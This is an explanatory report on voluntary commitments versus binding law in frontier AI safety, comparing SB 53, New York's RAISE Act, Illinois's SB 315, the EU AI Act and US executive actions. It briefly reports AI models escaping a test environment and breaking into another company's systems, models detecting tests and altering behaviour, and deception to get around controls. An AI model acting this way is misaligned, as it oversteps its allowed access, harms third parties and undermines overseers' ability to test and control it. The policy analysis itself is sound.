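# Voluntary restraint in frontier AI development: the case for and against it, and how companies respond to public advocacy

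## What does it mean to call AI development voluntary?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their models write text and code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help an attacker break into a network or make a biological weapon, and some of these companies' leaders warn that humans could lose control of the models.

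*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. People who disagree about this arrangement use the word "voluntary" in different senses. Some mean that nobody forces a company to build a model, some that nobody should force it to be careful, and some that it should be careful whether or not anyone forces it.

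### From training to release

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to give it broad knowledge. In post-training, they use further examples and rewards to make the model better at particular work, such as programming, and less likely to give answers the company does not want. They then connect the model to other software (a chat window, web search, filters that block dangerous requests) and release the system to users. After that, they monitor how it behaves and update it.

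Companies usually release a model in stages, and their own staff can use it before any customer does. Outsiders know least about models at that internal stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in isolated computer environments, "internal deployment" to employees, and "external deployment" to everyone else. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

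A company developing AI decides whether to build a model, how fast to go, what precautions to take, and when and to whom to release it. OpenAI made the last three kinds of decision in the second half of 2026. It paused some internal training, decided that frontier models should train without live internet access, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not met the company's safety standards.

Very few people inside a company make these choices. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticises OpenAI's governance, says the committee can "supposedly" halt a release.

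Government actions in the summer of 2026 showed some of the limits of this freedom. On June 2, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invited developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. The scheme was voluntary, and Trump included a clause stating that it should not be read as a licensing requirement. Ten days later, as DW reported, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

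These interventions all concerned access to finished models, not the decision to train one, which remains the least constrained of the four. State and European laws now add some duties, mostly about disclosure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separates the practices those laws require from the ones the company follows voluntarily.

### Three claims in one word

Driving offers a comparison. Nobody has to drive. It is a separate question whether drivers should set their own speed limits, and a separate one again whether a driver should slow down in fog on a road that has no limit. Someone can answer yes or no to each without contradiction. The corresponding claims about AI are these:

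- Building frontier AI is a choice.
- Governments should leave safety measures to the companies.
- Companies should choose restraint even where no law demands it.

A company can choose to build a model and still be required to take precautions, just as food sellers choose their business but have to obey hygiene laws. When speakers confuse different claims about what is voluntary, they most often reason that because nobody made a company build a model, nobody should make it take precautions.

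Trump supports self-regulation but shows little interest in the other two claims. On September 29, 2026, after a White House lunch with technology executives, he praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology. He also doesn't talk about building AI as something the country could decline to do. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in Ireland. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* pairs that remark with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comment that if China led, "nothing else would matter".

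Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds nearly the opposite combination of views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities and restated his long-standing support for regulation. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken without any law requiring them. He wrote that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He therefore treats building AI as a choice and asks for restraint now, but would not leave safety to the companies permanently.

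One can also think that companies are free to stop but that there is little point in asking them to. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, comes close to this view in the Los Angeles Times piece *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. She considers a slowdown possible "in theory" but the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic". The options she lists are for governments, which could hold companies responsible for the risks their technology poses or limit data centres' access to electricity and water.

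Conversely, a person who believes that advanced AI will arrive whatever any one company does can still want each builder to be careful. Amodei's September essay partly reflects this view. He argues that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". His argument shows that the first claim is ambiguous. A single company can clearly decline to build a model, but most of the disagreement is about whether the world can, which depends on what all the other companies and governments do.

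People can also support both self-regulation and restraint. Someone who distrusts regulators may want companies left alone but still expect them to hold back when a model looks dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounds a little like this when he says the company need not wait for legislation before acting on safety, but he fits this view only partly because he has also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards.

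### Who is asking whom, and for what

Public advocacy, meaning open efforts to change what companies or governments do about AI, comes in two kinds that are easy to confuse because both praise voluntary action. Officials such as Trump argue that companies should police themselves, while campaigners ask companies to hold back. A developer that writes thorough internal controls, hires an auditor and trains its next model on schedule would satisfy the officials but not campaigners who wanted a slower schedule. Those campaigners might be content if a court ordered the developer to stop, though the officials would object.

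Not every official favours self-policing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a "loss of control" over its models.

Campaigners have addressed developers directly since at least March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei now calls for a slowdown but still regards that letter as premature. His position shows that support for restraint can depend on when it is proposed.

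Independent researchers and watchdog groups also address the companies, usually through the press. David Krueger, a researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that it would be "insane" to hand AI systems the work of improving themselves unless they are clearly aligned, meaning that their goals match what their makers intended.

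Employees of AI companies have appealed to both their employers and the government. Nearly a thousand workers at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it may use their models, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and one policy specialist who had talked to many of them told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

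Public pressure on AI companies often comes from executives within the industry. Amodei signed the July statement to the government and then, in September, published an essay that called on his competitors to slow down too. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express, and within 72 hours Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta instead played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

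### The terms of the debate

Most of the vocabulary has a close equivalent in ordinary life.

| Term | Meaning | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by a company that no law required it to make and that it can usually withdraw | A café owner promises to give up plastic cups |
| Binding rule | A legal duty that an authority can enforce with penalties, orders or lawsuits | An inspector can close a café that has rats in the kitchen |
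| Self-regulation | Companies write, apply and check their own rules | Flatmates draw up a cleaning rota and check it themselves |
| Co-regulation | Companies write or choose the detailed rules, and a public authority requires, approves or enforces them | A school writes its own fire plan, and the fire service has to approve it |
| Safety framework | A developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them | A swimming pool posts a notice: if lifeguards hear thunder, everyone gets out |
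| Pause | A temporary stop to training, testing or releasing some class of models | A builder stops work until an engineer has looked at a crack |
| Pacing | Deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up | A builder adds one floor a month instead of two, so that inspectors can keep up |
| Unilateral commitment | A promise a company keeps whatever its rivals do | A shop closes on Sundays even if the shop opposite stays open |
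| Conditional commitment | A promise that applies only if rivals do the same | A shop closes on Sundays only if the shop opposite does too |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee | An auditor has a desk, a badge and a login at the firm under audit |
| Codification | Turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty | Many drivers already wear seat belts when parliament makes them compulsory |
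| Preemption | A national law's power to override state laws on the same matter | One national speed limit replaces the limits that each state had set |

AI safety frameworks rest on "if-then commitments". For instance, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then the developer adds specified protections before going further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, lists conditions for halting development among the frameworks' usual contents.

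Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, observe that voluntary commitments give companies the flexibility to try different ways of meeting a promise, but that companies face no penalty for carrying out only part of it, or none.

Most talk of pacing involves conditional commitments because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it, "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Embedded evaluators are an exception. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them "unilaterally", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, for a first round of assessments. Altman has also insisted that pacing differs from a pause,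 writing that progress would remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be".

Federal preemption matters because American states have moved faster than Congress on AI. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes any broad override.

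### Timeline

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute's open letter asks AI laboratories for a six-month pause.
- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- May 2024: Sixteen developers promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- July 21, 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
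- July 28, 2026: Employees of leading developers publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- September 12, 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and technology executives sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- November 2026: OpenAI signs agreements with four outside evaluators, and Amodei publishes his principles for legislation.

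## How does a voluntary commitment differ from a binding rule?

A voluntary commitment and a binding rule can call for the same precautions. When California's legislators passed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, in September 2025, they wrote that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as an industry practice. They made the practice compulsory because some developers' reporting was not consistent and complete enough to protect the public. This reasoning appears in the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and New York's legislators later repeated it almost word for word.

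Voluntary commitments and binding rules differ in who writes the duty, whom it covers, who checks compliance, what the consequences of a breach are, how a company can leave, and who can change the text. The table starts with the most voluntary arrangement.

| Instrument | Who writes the duty | Whom it covers | Who checks | What a breach costs | How a company can leave | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
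| Seoul commitments (2024) | Governments and companies agreed an outline; each company writes its own framework | Companies that signed | The companies, and any outsiders who take an interest | Reputation | It withdraws its promise or stops keeping it | Each company, for its own framework |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | The president | Developers that choose to take part | Government evaluators examine the model | No penalty | It stops sharing its models | The president |
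| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Independent experts, with official approval | Companies that sign | The EU's AI Office | An easier way of showing compliance with the AI Act | It withdraws its signature at any time | The AI Office can organise updates; each signatory decides whether to sign them |
| California's SB 53 | Legislators set the topics; the developer writes the framework | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties start at $500 million in revenue | The attorney general; an emergency agency receives reports | Up to $1 million per violation | It cannot, while it meets the thresholds | The developer, for its framework; legislators, for the law |
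| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California | The same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | It ends its models' link to New York | As in California; the new office can also add rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 (in stages from January 1, 2027) | As in California | The same thresholds | An independent auditor (from 2028), an emergency agency and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | It cannot, while it meets the thresholds | As in California |
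| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced | The AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall of the model | It leaves the EU market | EU lawmakers |

The Seoul commitments are the clearest example of self-regulation here. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, counts 20 signatories and suggests that the light wording reflects negotiations with the companies before the summit. A signatory can withdraw by announcing that it has changed its mind. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google withdrew an older pledge this way. It promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the promise in early 2025.

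### Three American state laws

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 is a form of co-regulation. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the protections against that risk, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer decides how to address each topic, but failing to follow its published framework is a violation, and the attorney general can sue.

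This gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that promises only to "consider" outside testing can hardly break its promise, unlike one that promises to commission two outside tests before every release. SB 53 discourages vague promises only indirectly. The framework has to be public, so anyone can compare it with a rival's, and the developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. The developer can also rewrite the framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

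The law also gives the state some information it can use to check on developers. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

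Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Legislators defined such incidents narrowly. If a model escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, the developer must report it only if someone is hurt, a catastrophic risk is realized, or the model deceived the developer to get around controls in a way that materially raised such a risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

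The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the same template from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York also requires more of the framework itself. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them.

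The larger difference is that New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office, naming its main owners and contacts, before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The developer must also pay a share of the office's costs, and it owes a further $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. The office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, which is not possible under California's law.

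Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports. Under the law, officially the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers need a disclosure statement from the day it takes effect, but the central duties, to publish and follow a framework and to hire an auditor, begin on January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

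Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law and describes any material deviations. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own framework, but the auditor is not required to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

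None of these laws lets members of the public sue a developer for a violation. The penalties are also small for these companies, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer starts to count as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90% before the law took effect, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. California also cut the penalty in SB 53 from $10 million, according to an analysis for its legislature. CSIS found more broadly that the most demanding state bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave out that requirement.

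### Europe's law and its optional code

The EU AI Act places duties directly on the providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. All of these providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires providers whose models could pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against cyberattack. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* gives the threshold for this group as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. CSIS adds that the EU can designate smaller models too, and that its list of risks includes large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

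These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, 2026). The delays that EU lawmakers have agreed to affect other parts of the Act. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026 (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2, 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

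Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, examine a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) allows fines for intentional or negligent infringements of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

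It is unclear how often the AI Office will use these powers. The European Commission says its first tool will be "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, and that it may use formal powers if those are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A large maximum fine is less of a deterrent if companies doubt that the office has time to investigate.

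The EU also has a voluntary instrument, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, but signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show that it does so in another way.

The European Commission expects a company that does not sign the code to explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the code's, according to its *General FAQ* (2025). The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing can help a company that faces a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine, according to the text of Article 101 on activeMind.legal.

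*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. That overstates the pressure, since Meta did refuse and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The accusation is partly fair, though, because a company that stays out still has to meet the Act's requirements, and doing so takes more effort than it would for a signatory.

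### An invitation and an order, ten days apart

In June 2026 the US government first invited developers to cooperate and then compelled one of them. Both steps followed Anthropic's release of its Mythos model to a restricted group in April. According to CSIS, the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself led the White House to consider government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe".

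Trump's executive order of June 2 invites developers to share models early so that officials can evaluate them for risks to national security and cybersecurity. The order also directs federal agencies to protect critical infrastructure from cyberthreats and creates a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. Developers face no penalty for declining the invitation and gain no legal protection by accepting it. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) stresses that such a review lets the government learn about a model, while accountability also requires standards and a way to compare a company's conduct with its commitments. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes for industry, so it has an interest in the alternative it recommends, but its distinction is useful. If officials found a serious problem during a review, the order would give them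 no power to stop the release.

On June 12 the government used other powers to issue an export-control directive against Mythos and its sister model, Fable. Anthropic had to obey, but it had some choice about how. It took both models offline for Americans too, which went further than the directive required. It may have had no narrower way to comply, because it did not know its users' nationality.

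OpenAI's case is harder to classify. The officials' request to restrict GPT-5.6 created no legal duty, but the government held export-control powers and used them against a competitor that same summer, so OpenAI's cooperation was probably less than fully voluntary in practice. The same doubt applies to the testing agreements that, as CSIS reports, five developers have signed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates frontier models.

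The June 12 directive was binding, but unlike an ordinary rule, it applied to two models from one company and lasted 18 days. SB 53, by contrast, applies to every developer above a published threshold, and those developers can read their duties in advance.

### How a promise can acquire legal force

Some uses of AI are illegal whether or not a company has promised to prevent them. Wildeford cites a political consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting. US regulators fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on automated phone calls. A safety promise usually goes beyond what existing law requires, and it becomes enforceable only if something ties it to a legal duty.

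Deception law applies when a company says one thing and does another. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. BBB National Programs cites the FTC's cases against DoNotPay and Air AI, which the agency accused of making unsubstantiated claims about their AI products. Those claims helped to sell the products. A pledge about catastrophic risk has less to do with what a customer is buying, so the FTC might find it harder to show that the pledge mattered to buyers.

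A company's legal risk also depends on the tense of its promise. "We test every model before release" is a statement of fact, and it is false if the company skips a test. "We will test every model" is not a lie if the company meant it at the time and later changed its plans. The risk is greater if the company never meant to keep the promise, or if it still advertises a practice it has dropped. SB 53's ban on false statements deals with part of this problem, because the attorney general need not show that any consumer was misled. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

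BBB National Programs also mentions the FTC's inquiry into consumer chatbots. The agency is using Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies for a study without alleging that they broke a promise or did anything else wrong. Their answers could lead to a deception case.

Negligence law can apply to companies that made no voluntary commitment. When someone sues over an injury, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it often looks at what similar companies do. Wildeford describes how a voluntary practice can become part of that standard. Several companies adopt it to deal with a known risk, experts come to regard it as sound, and it becomes common enough to count as best practice. A developer that skips it would then have to explain why if sued. Wildeford draws on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan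 Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. They apply negligence law to cases such as a company whose AI creates a destructive computer worm, or one that fails to take reasonable precautions against malicious users.

People can normally sue over a missing precaution only after someone has been harmed, which is late for a risk that could kill thousands of people. The injured person also has to show that the precaution would have prevented the harm. And companies may hesitate to adopt a new precaution if courts could later judge them by it.

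Legislators can also turn a published promise into a legal defence. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore avoid liability by having published both documents. This bill is separate from SB 315, the Illinois law on audits.

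A public pledge is not normally a contract, because nobody has given the company anything in return. If the company writes the same words into an agreement with a customer or an outside evaluator, the other party can sue if the company breaks them. The public usually cannot sue, and the two parties can agree to drop the clause at any time. A contract can also weaken a binding rule. SB 53, for example, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

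A company can also be sued by regulators and shareholders if it misleads investors about a fact that matters to the investment. A false claim to have tested every model could be grounds for a suit, especially if the company's value depends on its reputation for safety. US law gives some protection to forecasts and plans that come with suitable warnings, so a statement about present practice is again riskier than one about the future. However, securities law protects investors' money, and a company could endanger the public without misleading its shareholders. The three state laws focus instead on danger to the public, and do not count a fall in share value as damage.

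### One broken promise under three regimes

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue publishes this sentence in its safety framework: "Before we release a model, outside experts will test whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon." A rival then launches a product earlier than expected. To keep up, the developer releases its next model after a short internal test, with no outside testing.

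Under a purely voluntary regime, a company that skips an outside test does not have to tell anyone. The public may find out if an employee talks to a journalist or if outsiders notice that the release documents do not mention such a test. The company then faces criticism, and perhaps some resignations. The FTC might act if the company had told customers that the test took place. If the company had said nothing, the FTC may have no case to bring, and the model stays on sale.

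Under California's SB 53, the company must publish a report when it releases the model, summarising how far outside evaluators were involved. If they were not involved, the company can either admit it, which reveals the broken promise, or mislead the public, which is a further violation. The attorney general has to prove only that the company broke its written commitment, not that the model is dangerous. The penalty for that violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.005% of the company's revenue, and the law does not allow the state to order the model off the market. A company that expected to lose far more than $1 million by waiting might decide to release the model and pay the penalty.

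The EU's AI Office would first ask whether the company had met its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, whatever its framework promised. CSIS notes that the AI Act does not require outside evaluation, so the company could argue that its internal test was good enough. If the company had signed the code, the office would also check its conduct against the code's text. The office would probably begin with a dialogue, and could then ask for the test results and examine the model itself. If the company was found to have negligently failed in its duty, the Commission could fine it up to $600 million, after giving it a chance to respond, or require it to withdraw the model. The EU could impose a far heavier penalty than California, but proving that the company broke its promise would not be enough.

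If the company deletes the sentence the day before the release, it has broken no promise under the voluntary regime, although it may still have to explain itself to the press. In California it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but SB 53 does not let the state reject a weak justification, and the attorney general would have a harder case. In the EU the deletion makes little difference, because the company's duty to assess the risk never depended on that sentence.

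## What is the case for leaving safety and pace to the companies?

When safety is voluntary, a company can delete a safety promise the day before a release. People who defend that freedom argue that companies know more than governments, that early laws address the wrong dangers, that voluntary practices are easier to correct than laws, that regulation protects the biggest firms, and that an American law slowing AI would help China. They rarely claim that companies are more virtuous than governments.

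In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei used several of these arguments to explain why Anthropic had until then asked only for transparency laws. He also wrote that the time for such caution had passed, so he now accepts many of the premises but not the conclusion.

### Companies know more than regulators

Safety rules work only if the people who write them understand the models. Developers understand their own models better than officials do, and officials cannot easily catch up, so developers should write the rules.

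Amodei credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with the general point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up after the 2010 spill, noticed a similar problem in other technical industries, where few people have the necessary expertise and the government cannot match what companies pay them. The pay gap is very wide in AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000.

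But the people who know most about a model also earn money from releasing it, so they may not want strict rules even if they know how to write good ones. Governments can also acquire expertise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, and that its reviewers can still assess how most of them perform.

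Defenders can reply that those devices are mostly narrow systems, such as software that reads X-rays, and that frontier models are harder to judge. Rost notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one. An outsider would need long access and very experienced staff. This is a good reason to use the companies' experts, but it doesn't show that the companies should have the last word. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) defends industry bodies because they draw on developers' expertise, and it also makes recommendations for national regulators.

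### Early rules fix on the wrong risks

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can steer a technology most easily when it is young, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, the technology is hard to change. Defenders of self-regulation emphasize how hard it is to foresee effects early on. They argue that lawmakers in 2023 could not tell which AI risks would matter most. A law aimed at the wrong ones would cost money and protect nobody, so in their view it was better to let companies experiment.

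Amodei cites Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that a company with a fixed list of requirements will very likely spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that matter little, and find that the list left out some of the biggest risks. Wildeford adds an older example, the US law requiring environmental reviews of major projects. The reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that would have helped the environment.

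The best objection is the second half of the dilemma, that waiting for clear evidence can mean waiting for a disaster. Wildeford recalls that a 1911 dam collapse killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. People could learn from that failure because it was local, whereas a catastrophe that killed most of humanity would leave nobody to pass a law afterward.

Defenders answer that testing can uncover a risk before anyone is hurt, and that a government can require companies to disclose their tests before it decides what else to require. Anthropic took this position in 2025, but it works only while the risks remain unclear. Amodei thinks that period ended in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed how much damage AI could do to cybersecurity. He now wants an authority modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test large models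 for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a release. Anyone who still favors waiting has to explain which of these dangers does not warrant concern.

### Voluntary practice adapts faster than law

Even a well-aimed rule can go out of date, because AI models change within months and Congress can take several years to act. A company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it learns something, so the framework should fit current models better than a statute would. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before the government turned them into regulations.

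But a company can use the same freedom to weaken its framework. Rost cites Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which some observers saw as a weakening. No outside body had the power to object or demand a justification.

Wildeford replies that public backsliding can provoke anger and bring on regulation, which gives companies a reason to keep their word. He admits that this depends on governments and the public paying attention. Legislators can also make a binding rule more flexible. Under the FDA's "predetermined change control plans", a manufacturer and the agency agree in advance which changes to an AI device need no new approval and which trigger a review. A frontier AI law could borrow that method, letting companies update their models and practices quickly without allowing them to lower the standard on their own.

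### Rules favour large incumbents

Complying with regulation has fixed costs. A developer needs lawyers, testers and perhaps an auditor whether it earns $10 million a year or $10 billion, and the expense hurts the smaller company more. Regulation can therefore protect the leading companies from new competitors.

Karpf makes a related charge, that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give the company an advantage over its rivals. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to benefit itself. But Karpf wants officials to enforce the law more aggressively, not leave AI companies alone, and he calls it a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation. Large companies can also write voluntary standards to suit themselves.

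Legislators can also exempt smaller companies from the main duties, as the three state laws do below $500 million in revenue. Defenders might rightly reply that a company just above the line has the same duties as one forty times its size, but a company with half a billion dollars in revenue can afford an auditor. Their argument is stronger against a rule based only on computing power, such as Amodei's June proposal to test every model above a threshold, because a well-funded startup could reach that threshold before it had much revenue.

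### Slowing by law would hand the lead to China

This argument assumes that the country with the best AI will gain decisive power, that an American law can slow only developers within its reach, and that Chinese developers would carry on. If all three are true, slowing AI by law would give China the lead. President Trump takes this view, and Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports him insisting that the US must not lose the race.

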